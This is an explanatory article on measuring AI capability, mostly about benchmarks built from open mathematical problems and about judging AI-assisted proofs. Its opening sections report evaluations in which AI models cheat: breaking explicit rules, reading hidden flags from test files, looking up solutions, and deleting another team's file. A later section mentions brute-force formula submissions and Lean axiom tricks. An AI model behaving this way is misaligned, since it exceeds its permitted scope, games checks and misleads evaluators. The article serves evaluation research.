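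A model's written reasoning can also help show whether it broke a rule by accident. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. All five models cheated in its cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When testers asked about the cheating afterwards, the models said it was wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* adds that GPT-5.6 Sol noted that some actions were against the rules and then carried them out, which is hard to call accidental. AISI's counts are minimum estimates because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

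Cheating rates differ greatly between models. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models on ordinary tasks that offered a chance to cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 settings, with five runs of each variant. In one, the tester asked an agent to free up space in a shared file store, and the agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which averages results over the scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. According to InternetUA, the figure was 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

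These rates measure how often an agent takes a bad route, not how well it does the work, so an idle agent would rank first because it would never cheat. The rates are also specific to Gray Swan's scenarios, so nobody can use them to correct a score on another benchmark. A model that rarely cheats when it can finish the job honestly may cheat more often on a task it can't solve.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) measured how much cheating raised scores on one benchmark by giving 22 models 23 hacking tasks, in which the aim was to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average, but 37.1 percent of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution or reading the flag from the test's own files. The average fell to 26.1 percent when the passes that involved cheating were not counted.

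Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat. With the strictest instructions, the cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions made four models cheat more. The models also searched the web less and probed the test's computers more. This shift is some evidence that they were pursuing the flag, by the standard used for Romeo and the wall, because they turned to another route when one became less acceptable.

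Throwing out passes obtained by cheating makes the score more trustworthy, but it may underrate a model. A model that looked up a solution might have been able to solve the task unaided, and the record of that run can't show whether it could. To find out, the tester has to cut off the internet, move the flags out of the model's reach and run the same tasks again.

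## Building benchmarks from unsolved mathematical problems

Testers hide answers because a model might copy them. *Open problems*, precisely stated questions to which nobody has published an answer, appeal to benchmark designers because there is no answer to hide. A model may have read about partial results, as a mathematician would, but it can't have memorised a full solution.

Skilled people have also tried and failed to solve many of these problems. Their failures are a rough baseline, because a standard method or a lucky guess is unlikely to solve a problem that specialists have worked on for decades without success. A solution to an open problem is valuable in itself, unlike another correct answer to an exam question.

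AI companies announced many such solutions in 2026, but a list of successes isn't a test. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, agree with the mathematician Terence Tao that companies seldom disclose which problems their models failed on, what the attempts cost or how much people helped. As with blind search, successes are hard to interpret without the number of tries. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems and in October 2026 released results on 372 of them. Full solutions made up 63 percent of these results, so the model fully solved about 6 percent of the original 4,000. That rate can't be calculated from the released results alone. The builders of a benchmark fix the list of problems in advance and report the failures too.

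### Choosing problems that people have tried to solve

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom collects them on a website, which listed 652 unsolved problems in August 2026. Bloom had criticised people for treating the site as a measure of AI progress, because the problems vary so much. Some are famous problems that specialists have failed to solve for decades. Others are problems that mathematicians had forgotten until the site listed them, and that took only small changes to well-known methods to solve.

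For the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, Bloom chose the 68 unsolved problems that seemed the most difficult and interesting. A human solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal. No solution was supposed to lead immediately to another, but seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. A single insight about these sets might solve several problems at once and cause a jump in the score.

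Bloom admits that the choice is personal and that other mathematicians would have chosen different problems. The list still works as a target set in advance, because Bloom made it before anyone knew which problems the models would solve.

Epoch AI runs that benchmark and another called FrontierMath: Open Problems. *About FrontierMath* explains that working mathematicians propose the problems and a board of three mathematicians reviews them. To qualify for even the lowest of four levels of importance, a problem must have been posed at least ten years ago and worked on by at least two independent teams.

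*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) uses much more obscure problems: 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. An earlier team had started with 2,649 conjectures and asked Google's model Gemini to pick 500 that were interesting but not famous. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37 percent of the final set. For 47 percent of the conjectures, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references. Problems like these may be unsolved only because nobody has seriously tried to solve them, so human failure is a weak baseline.

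### Making sure that a problem is still open

A problem can also seem open because the testers haven't read the paper that solves it. In *Formal Conjectures*, Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, of which 1,642 are open conjectures. They chose 100 of the open conjectures as a fixed test, and 17 of these have since been reclassified as solved. For three of the 17, the answer was already in the literature.

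Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, collected 12,151 research problems and labelled 46 percent of them "unassessed" because the original lists did not give their current status. They also measured how much it helps a model to be able to find an existing solution. They gave seven AI agents 40 recently solved problems. Without internet access, the agents each solved between zero and seven. With access, they solved up to 27, nearly always after fetching the published solution.

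For this reason, Epoch AI cuts its agents off from the internet in the Erdős benchmark, even though the problems were open when the test began. The agents get an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

### Stating the question exactly

Mathematicians often leave out conditions that their colleagues take for granted. One Erdős problem is whether a polynomial has infinitely many values that are not divisible by a certain power of any prime. The answer is trivially no if that power of some prime divides every value, but the original wording did not exclude this case. People trying to translate the problem into Lean found that it needed several extra conditions, which Bloom's website now includes.

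Firsching and colleagues have corrected 291 formal statements that did not match the intended question. In more than four-fifths of these cases, the original wording was clear and the mistake came from translating it into Lean. To catch such mistakes, they add easy facts that should follow from each new definition and check that Lean can prove them. They also run automatic provers on the open conjectures and their negations. If a prover quickly settles a famous conjecture, the formal statement is usually wrong.

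An audit of a second fixed test, of 100 statements that are not open, found 14 that differed from their sources. Only three were weaker than intended, which might make them too easy to prove. Three such errors matter little on this test, where the systems proved between 22 and 68 percent of the statements. But if the best model scored 3 percent on a test of open problems, the same error rate could account for its whole score. Firsching and colleagues therefore inspect every proof of an open conjecture by hand, even after it passes Lean's check.

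The same caution applies to OpenAI's October 2026 release. It included complete Lean proofs for 42 percent of its results, but when Leech and colleagues wrote about the results a few days later, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

### Testing an object with a program

Open problems have no answer key, so testers need another way to recognise a solution. Each way of checking works for different problems and produces different errors.

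| Way of checking | Problems it can admit | How a wrong or trivial answer can pass |
|---|---|---|
| A program tests a number, formula or construction | Those that ask for a definite object | The object passes a limited test by coincidence, or by a method that explains nothing |
| Lean checks a proof | Those that someone can state in Lean | The formal statement is easier than the intended one |
| Experts or models judge an argument | Any that someone can answer in writing | The judges miss a gap or share a mistake |

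*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 problems whose solutions are much harder to find than to check. One problem involves Latin squares, which are grids where each symbol appears once in every row and column. The task is to find three 10 by 10 Latin squares such that laying any two on top of each other gives all 100 possible pairs of symbols exactly once. Nobody knows whether three such squares exist, but a computer could check a proposed set instantly. Other problems require a construction that beats the published record, or an exact formula for a quantity that mathematicians can calculate only as a decimal.

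For the formulas, the program usually checks whether the first 20 digits are correct. A model can pass this check by submitting code that calculates the digits by brute force, which adds nothing to what was already known. The rules forbid this, and a language model inspects each answer for forbidden methods. GPT-5.6 Sol Max scored highest, solving 13 problems (11.5 percent). Another 16 of its answers passed the numerical check but broke the rules. Counting them would have raised its score to about 26 percent.

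A formula can also match by coincidence. For one integral, GPT-5.4 Pro proposed

Γ(1/4)² ÷ (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² ÷ √π

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A match to 20 digits is worth about 66 bits. The formula has about 24 symbols, so at 6 bits each it takes 144 bits to write. By the earlier rule of subtracting the length of the description, 20 digits would not be enough, because somebody who searched through all formulas of this length would find a great many false matches. But Wang and colleagues found that this formula matches to 140 digits, which is worth 465 bits and leaves a net score of 321. Experts have also verified it.

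*AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which even a perfect match to the required values can be worthless. Five staircase paths lead from one corner of a 3 by 3 grid to the opposite corner without crossing the diagonal. The task is to find a natural rule that gives one path the value 0, two the value 1, one the value 2 and one the value 3, and that also produces the right values for larger grids. Counting the whole squares between the path and the diagonal works. But anyone who knows the required values can also match them by listing the paths in any order and assigning the values down the list. The answer then comes from whoever assigned the values, as it does when someone interprets a waterfall as performing a computation.

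The experts whom Cainelli and colleagues consulted knew of no formal test that separates natural rules from arbitrary ones. In the team's benchmark of 29 open problems, a language model therefore judges each rule that passes the numerical check, and an expert has to review the rules the model approves.

FrontierMath: Open Problems has a separate checking program for each problem. Epoch AI tests these programs on similar problems with known solutions, but this doesn't catch every fault. According to the *FrontierMath* changelog, Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

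The main drawback of this approach is that most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement. A program that tests individual objects can't check such a proof.

### Checking a proof in Lean

A proof in Lean can settle any problem that someone can state in Lean. For OEIS Open and FrontierMath Erdős, the model has to prove either the conjecture or its negation.

An agent could cheat by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or by adding the conjecture to Lean's axioms. Lean's developers have written a program called Comparator to prevent this. It compiles the proof away from the agent's computer, requires the proof to use the tester's statement and definitions, and allows only Lean's three standard axioms.

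Adamczewski first used an older program, SafeVerify, which accepted Claude Opus 4.8's proofs for 147 of the 492 integer conjectures. Comparator's results agreed closely with SafeVerify's. It rejected the proofs for five of the 147 because the conjectures' formal statements had an unusual defect, and it accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had been unable to finish checking, which brought the total to 144.

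Testers who require proofs in Lean may also miss good mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a solution by an OpenAI model that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the argument relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain. A model with the right idea could easily use up its budget before finishing such a proof.

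### Asking experts or models to judge

Ordinary written proofs avoid this burden, but somebody has to read them. For the second round of First Proof, mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved but not published, so the organisers knew that every problem had a solution. Thirty expert referees marked 39 submissions, with two or three referees per submission. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the best model answered six or seven of the ten correctly. Testing the next generation of models would take the same amount of expert work.

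*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used language models as judges instead. It has 82 open problems, 46 in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics. Seven models could work on each problem for up to 12 hours without internet access, and four of them then judged every answer, including their own. The table shows how many problems each judge considered solved by the five leading models.

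| Contestant | GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | Kimi-K3 as judge | GLM-5.3 as judge | Qwen3.8-Max as judge | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 6.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.5% |

Every judge ranked GPT-6 Astra first. Qwen3.8-Max, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, the full-size models that anyone can download, scored between 5.5 and 6.7 percent. Two smaller models scored 2.4 and 3.7 percent.

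The ranking of the models below first place depends on the judge. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted more answers from the two OpenAI models than any other judge did, and fewer from the three downloadable models. It may favour reasoning that resembles its own or notice errors that the other judges miss, but we can't tell which from the verdicts alone.

All four judges accepted eight of GPT-6 Astra's answers, and at least one judge accepted another seven. Its score ranges from 9.8 to 18.3 percent, depending on how many judges have to agree. Even unanimous judges may share a mistake. In one physics problem, Kimi-K3 checked its program against a second program, and their results matched because both contained the same error.

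Li and colleagues say independent experts still need to confirm the judges' verdicts, and they recommend having experts mark a sample without seeing those verdicts. Testers could also mix in proofs with known errors and count how many the judges accept, much as Zheng's team tested a judge by submitting a constant reply.

### From Erdős's first problem to a verdict

The first problem on Bloom's website dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and is probably the one that had been open longest. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property. So does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller.

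Erdős wanted to know how small the largest member, *N*, can be in a set of *n* positive whole numbers if every selection from the set has a different total. There are 2^*n* selections and no total exceeds *n* × *N*, so *N* has to be at least about 2^*n*/*n*. Erdős conjectured a much stronger limit, that *N* is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Mathematicians had found large sets in which *N* was about 22 percent of 2^*n*, but nobody knew whether the percentage could keep falling towards zero.

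The problem was old enough and had received enough attention to meet Bloom's standard for the benchmark. A program that tests objects could not have graded solutions to it, because no single set can refute the conjecture. If someone found a set at 10 percent, the true limit might still be 5 percent. Such a program could check whether a set beats the 22 percent record, but that is a different objective. The whole conjecture can be written as one Lean statement, which a model has to prove or disprove.

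GPT-6 Astra disproved it. Its proof shows that, for any percentage above zero, some set has an *N* below that percentage of 2^*n*. The proof converts a sequence of square matrices of fractions, whose determinants shrink towards zero, into sets of the required kind. It doesn't establish how large the sets have to be. Comparator accepted the proof, which had taken the model 27 hours and cost $405.

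This result cost more than the benchmark's $300 limit, so it did not count. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices when Adamczewski and Bloom ran the test, so they calculated its spending from an older model's prices, which were about half as high, and only found the overrun once they knew the real prices. In one of three further attempts with different budgets and settings, the model disproved the conjecture again, at a cost of $1,384. Bloom thinks the two disproofs are essentially the same, and has since reworked the argument in terms of lattices (regular grids of points in space) to make it easier to understand.

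The official score did not change, even though a longstanding conjecture had been resolved. That is frustrating, but a tester who raised the $300 limit after seeing the result would be choosing the target after the test, and the four other models had to stay within that limit.

### What the budget buys

The results depend heavily on the choice of problems, the way of checking and the amount of work each model could do.

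| Benchmark | Problems | Checked by | Limit per attempt | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OEIS Open | 492 | Lean | $50 | Claude Opus 4.8, 30% |
| OEIS Open Lite, a random sample of OEIS Open | 100 | Lean | $200 | Claude Fable 5, 44% |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | Lean | $300 and 72 hours | GPT-6 Astra, 3% |
| OpenProblemBench | 82 | Four language models | 12 hours | GPT-6 Astra, 14.0% |

GPT-6 Astra's scores of 3 and 14 percent are closer than they look. Qwen3.8-Max, as a judge, accepted nine of GPT-6 Astra's answers in OpenProblemBench, but only one was to a mathematics problem, about 2 percent of the 46 in the benchmark. The other eight were in physics, where many problems ask for an extension of an existing construction.

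GPT-5.5 solved 26 percent of the integer conjectures with the $50 limit, and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 22 percent. AlphaProof Nexus, a more elaborate system that Google DeepMind built for such proofs, had earlier solved 9 percent. Access to the library of papers made no difference. Spending ten times as much on each conjecture raised the share solved by roughly ten percentage points.

Adamczewski reports an average cost of $10 for each conjecture that Claude Opus 4.8 solved, which excludes the cost of failed attempts. If each of the 345 failed attempts used its full $50, the whole run cost about $127 per solved conjecture. The same calculation for the Erdős problems gives about $10,000 per solved problem, since GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 with up to $300 for each attempt.

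Epoch AI then made further attempts with the same model, some with much larger budgets. Including the official run, the attempts cost more than $220,000 in total. The model solved five of the 68 problems at least once. It succeeded in all six attempts at problem 74 and all four attempts at problem 126, the two it had solved in the official run. For each of the other three, some attempts succeeded and some failed. Another 172 attempts, spread over 56 problems, all failed.

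GPT-6 Astra's 3 percent therefore came from problems it solves reliably, not from a small chance of solving each one, so repeating the official run would mostly have produced the same two successes.

### Misjudged difficulty and impossible tasks

Nobody can be sure how hard an open problem is until someone solves it. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports an AI solution to a conjecture that the mathematician Will Brian and a colleague published in 2019 and could not prove. Brian had placed the problem in the lowest of four levels of importance and planned to publish the AI's solution. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed the problem from the benchmark because it decided in hindsight that the problem was not important enough.

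That may have been correct, but removing problems after AI has solved them is risky. A problem often looks easier once its solution is known, so a tester who keeps removing solved problems for being too easy will never see much progress. It would be safer to leave the success on the record and publish the lower rating beside it. Epoch AI tries to avoid such cases by giving new problems the lower rating when in doubt.

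Some tasks may be impossible. A program can confirm that three Latin squares of a given size are mutually orthogonal, but if no such squares exist, no answer will pass. Epoch AI estimates that between 10 and 40 percent of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems have no solution that its programs could accept. If 15 of the 50 problems have no acceptable solution, a perfect solver would score only 70 percent.

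Epoch AI leaves out problems that most mathematicians think have no solution, such as finding a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis. In September 2026, it removed a problem because it was no longer confident that there was a counterexample small enough to check.

Benchmarks that use Lean mostly avoid this difficulty, because a model can disprove a false conjecture. A small risk remains, since some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from Lean's axioms.

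### Scores near zero

A test on which nearly every model scores zero is of little use for comparing them. In the official run of FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the four other models solved none. If two successes were split at random between two equally good models, one model would get both about half the time.

The repeated attempts are better evidence that GPT-6 Astra was ahead. It solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, each time for less than $300. Each of the other four models failed at both problems, which would have been very unlikely for a model of equal ability.

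Designers can also add easier tasks, as HorizonMath does by including ten problems that people have already solved. The weakest model in the comparison, Kimi K2.6, solved one of them and GPT-5.6 Sol Max solved seven, so these problems can distinguish between models that score zero on all the open ones. Unlike open problems, though, they don't protect against memorised answers.

Li and colleagues give credit for partial progress, which their judges grade as trivial, nontrivial or a breakthrough. This produces a score for every model, but the judges disagree about partial progress even more than about full solutions. One judge rated 60 percent of Qwen3.8-Max's unsuccessful attempts as nontrivial or better, while another rated 91 percent that way.

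### What happens to problems once they're solved

An open problem can test for an original discovery only once, because later models may learn the published solution in training. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of its 68 problems as solved by October 29, 2026, about two months after the benchmark appeared. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release.

Epoch AI retires each problem in FrontierMath: Open Problems once a person or an AI solves it. It doesn't give models percentage scores, because the set of problems keeps changing. Firsching and colleagues move solved conjectures to another category and publish new fixed sets, on which every system starts at zero. They keep the old sets unchanged so researchers can follow progress.

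Epoch AI plans to filter the results of FrontierMath Erdős. It can leave out problems solved before the date a new model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. This is fair, but scores will tend to fall because the remaining problems are those nobody had solved by then. On the 51 problems still open at the end of October, GPT-6 Astra's official score would be zero.

Yao, Wang and Zhang reuse solved problems to test whether a model can rediscover a solution it has not seen. A model's training date is not enough to guarantee that the solution is new to it. Of their 110 recently solved problems, 55 have solutions that credit an AI with the key mathematics, and a later model built from that AI might reproduce the solution even if its training data contains no published copy. They therefore check where each solution came from and exclude the problem when testing models related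 to an AI credited with its solution.

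## What a solved open problem shows about its solver

When an AI system solves an open problem, a proof checker can verify the proof but not how the system arrived at it. The system may have worked the proof out alone, found it in an obscure journal, or finished an argument that an expert had nearly completed. A tester needs a record of the work as well as the proof to draw a conclusion about the solver.

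### Who did what on the Riemann hypothesis

The most famous problem that AI has helped to solve is the Riemann hypothesis. It concerns the zeta function, which for any number *s* above 1 is the endless sum

1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + ...

Bernhard Riemann extended this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. In 1859 he conjectured that wherever the function equals zero, apart from the negative even numbers, the real part is exactly 1/2. These zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula predicts 78,628 primes below a million, and the actual number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the formula is off by at most about 550 there.

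On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and a short note. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code within about a day. Experts had already written and vetted a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's main library, so Alpöge and Claude could not choose a convenient wording. Two programs confirmed that the new theorem matched that statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

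Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the zeta function. From there, Alpöge writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

One step of the proof shows what Claude added. The proof is based on a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler, related problem, in which some solutions count several times. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repeated counting. Alpöge and Claude imitated it by linking many copies of a construction called a theta lift into a chain. Claude proposed the chain's length, which is √*X* links for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, or a thousand links when *X* is a million.

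Alpöge's timeline begins on October 6 with a result that OpenAI had announced and ends with the full proof on November 16. The proof is therefore evidence of what Claude could do when working with an expert who had prepared for this problem for years and starting from a rival company's result. Claude's part was probably essential, since people without AI had failed for 167 years, but nobody has tested whether Alpöge's part was also essential.

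### Earlier work behind the Yang–Mills proof

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Physicists have calculated with it for decades, often by replacing space and time with a grid of points. To show that the theory is well defined, somebody had to prove that the results approach a consistent limit as the grid becomes finer. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute included this proof in one of its seven Millennium Prize problems, along with a proof of the "mass gap", which means that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero.

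OpenAI's AI proved in October 2026 that the theory exists in four dimensions, but the mass gap was still open in late November. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise the work of interpreting them.

For Yang–Mills, that job went to a committee of five, chaired by the physicist David Gross and including Arthur Jaffe, who had co-written the official description of the prize problem. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. A weak statement could be satisfied by simpler quantum theories that mathematicians have long known how to construct, such as one whose particles never interact.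 The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. Because the committee wrote these tests after OpenAI had offered its own theorem, passing them is better evidence than proving that theorem alone.

Douglas and colleagues also found that the earlier work on which the construction rests "is not properly credited". Full credit is fair to the people who did that work, and a tester also needs it to tell how much the AI added. Every mathematician builds on earlier results, so the AI should be compared with a capable person who has read the same papers. If those papers already contained most of the construction, the AI's achievement was to complete it.

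### Old answers and easier questions

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed them, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that solved them. This was useful, because specialists had overlooked some of those papers for years, but it showed skill at searching the literature rather than at solving open problems. Lean wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because it checks whether a proof is correct, not whether it is new.

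*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, a Google DeepMind study from early 2026, shows how often this happens. Tony Feng and colleagues ran an AI agent on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open, then had people check the promising answers. They reached a firm verdict on 200 of those answers.

| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading of the question that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
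| Correct for the intended question, with a solution already in the literature | 8 |
| Correct for the intended question and apparently new | 5 |

Of the 63 answers that were mathematically correct, only five (8 percent) seemed to be new solutions to the intended problem. Feng's team concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. They also warned that a model may reproduce a proof from its training material without identifying the source.

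The 50 misread questions were often trivial in the form the agent answered. A small slip can make a problem trivial, as with Erdős problem 124, which the AI system Aristotle solved in a weak form in November 2025. The problem is to determine when every large enough whole number is a sum of distinct powers of certain bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. The version Aristotle solved also allowed the number 1, the zeroth power of every base.

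With the 1s included, the proof takes a few lines. Arrange the powers in order: 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. If no number on the list is more than one larger than the sum of all those before it, the list can produce every whole number. The powers of a base *d* that are smaller than *x* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1). For bases 3, 4 and 7, these sums total at least

(*x* − 1) × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6) = *x* − 1

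which is just enough. Without the three 1s, the guaranteed total falls to *x* − 4, and the argument fails.

A solved problem can also be easier than its famous name suggests. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time if an outside force acts on the fluid. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that the version without a force is more interesting and probably much harder. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites an analysis by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof did not correspond to the written one. Someone who judges the reasoning in such a paper may therefore be judging an argument that no computer has checked.

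### Proofs that check every case

A computer can settle some open problems by brute force once somebody has reduced them to a finite number of cases. By the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours on any flat map. There are infinitely many maps, but in 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken produced a list of nearly two thousand arrangements of countries and showed that every map contains at least one of them. A computer then took about 1,200 hours to confirm that the smallest map to need a fifth colour couldn't contain any arrangement on the list, so no such map can exist. The computer didn't need to understand maps, because Appel and Haken, building on earlier mathematicians' work, had turned the problem into a long routine calculation.

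The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem needed less human preparation. The problem is whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible up to 7,824 and impossible from 7,825 on. There are about 10^2,355 ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825, too many to try one by one. A program split the problem into about a million parts, and their logic solver then ruled out vast groups of colourings at once. The solver finished in two days on 800 processors.

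The triples proof took up 200 terabytes. At 40 characters a line, the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof come to about 0.7 gigabytes, so the triples proof is some 300,000 times longer. A proof's length doesn't show how much ingenuity it took, so a tester who wants to use an open problem should instead ask whether a general-purpose solver could settle it with the computing power available.

Brute force alone cannot prove the Riemann hypothesis. In 2021 Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian reported that roughly the first 12 trillion zeros all had a real part of 1/2, which left infinitely many to check. If an AI proves a statement like this partly by calculation, the ingenuity lies in reducing the infinite problem to a finite one, and the tester should find out whether the AI made that reduction.

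### The race for high-rank elliptic curves

Some searches are neither blind nor based on a new idea, because the solver uses a good idea that somebody else had. A recent example involves elliptic curves, which have equations such as

*y*² = *x*³ + 17

Mathematicians look for points on the curve whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions. The line through two such points usually meets the curve at a third. For example, the line through (−2, 3) and (2, 5) meets this curve again at (1/4, 33/8). The *rank* of a curve is roughly the number of independent starting points needed to produce all the others in this way, and this curve has rank 2.

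Curves of high rank are very rare. In 2006 Noam Elkies found one with a rank of at least 28 by constructing a family of curves that all had many independent points, then searching it for members with even more. Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* that AI-assisted searches between August and November 2026 used Elkies's 2006 technique to raise the record to at least 32.

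A computer can quickly check that 32 given points are independent, so the success is not in doubt. But the idea that made the search practical was twenty years old. To measure what AI added, a tester could run an ordinary program with the same technique and computing time and see what rank it reached. If it also reached 32, the record would be evidence of little more than a large amount of computing.

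The open question behind the race is whether the ranks of elliptic curves have an upper limit. No single curve can answer it, since even a curve of rank 1,000 would leave open a limit of 1,001. Answering it requires a proof about all elliptic curves, and so far the better searches haven't produced a way to find one.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also searches, by having a language model propose changes to programs and keeping the versions that do better. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solution on 23, equalled it on 36 and fell short on eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. The system is impressive because it got such results in several areas of mathematics, which no single improvement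 would have shown.

### How hard people had tried

Earlier mathematicians' failure to solve a problem is a useful baseline only if they seriously tried. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, examined all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to the field's main preprint server between March 1 and August 20, 2026. In 1,712 of them, the authors disclosed that AI had made a substantive contribution, such as part of a proof. Those papers yielded 717 records of named open problems, 510 of them labelled as fully solved.

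Only 329 of the records give the year the problem was posed. Of those problems, 92 date from before 2000 and 36 from 2026. If a problem was posed in March and solved by August, perhaps nobody had tried and failed to solve it. Its author may even have posed and solved it in the same paper.

Age is not a reliable sign of difficulty either. The oldest problem on the survey's solved list is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which says that 2^*n* − 7 is a perfect square only when *n* is 3, 4, 5, 7 or 15. Ramanujan posed it in 1913, and Trygve Nagell proved it in 1948. Since the entry names Aristotle, which writes Lean proofs, the 2026 paper probably translated the known result into Lean. The list also includes Borsuk's problem from 1933, which Jeff Kahn and Gil Kalai answered in 1993 with counterexamples in high dimensions. Jin and colleagues used a language model to assign the labels from the authors'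 own descriptions, and warn that the labels don't establish that a solution is correct or new.

Partial results give a better idea of how much effort has gone into a problem without solving it. In 1974 Norman Levinson proved that at least a third of the zeta function's zeros, apart from those at the negative even numbers, have a real part of 1/2. By 2020 mathematicians had raised this lower bound to about 41.6 percent, a gain of some eight percentage points in 46 years. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude had raised it to 67.2 percent. The slow progress before then is good evidence that specialists had no easy way to raise the bound, and that Claude's improvement was not routine.

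### Unreported attempts and human help

Claude made that advance while failing at another task: an Anthropic staff member had asked it to "take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis". Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* describes a run with 60 sub-agents, about 650 failed ideas and little human input beyond encouragement. Anthropic reported the failure along with the success, so readers know that it had asked for a different result from the one it published.

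Companies often give less information. Adamczewski lists three sets of AI results, announced between May and August 2026, for which nobody outside the companies could calculate a success rate: the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and ten results that OpenAI announced together. Suppose a model has a 1 in 500 chance of solving each of a thousand famous problems. It will solve two on average, and has an 86 percent chance of solving at least one. Someone who hears only about the successes may think it can solve most problems of this kind.

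Unreported attempts affect how often we should expect the model to succeed again. But they don't make luck a plausible explanation for a long proof, because random typing would almost never produce one in any realistic number of tries.

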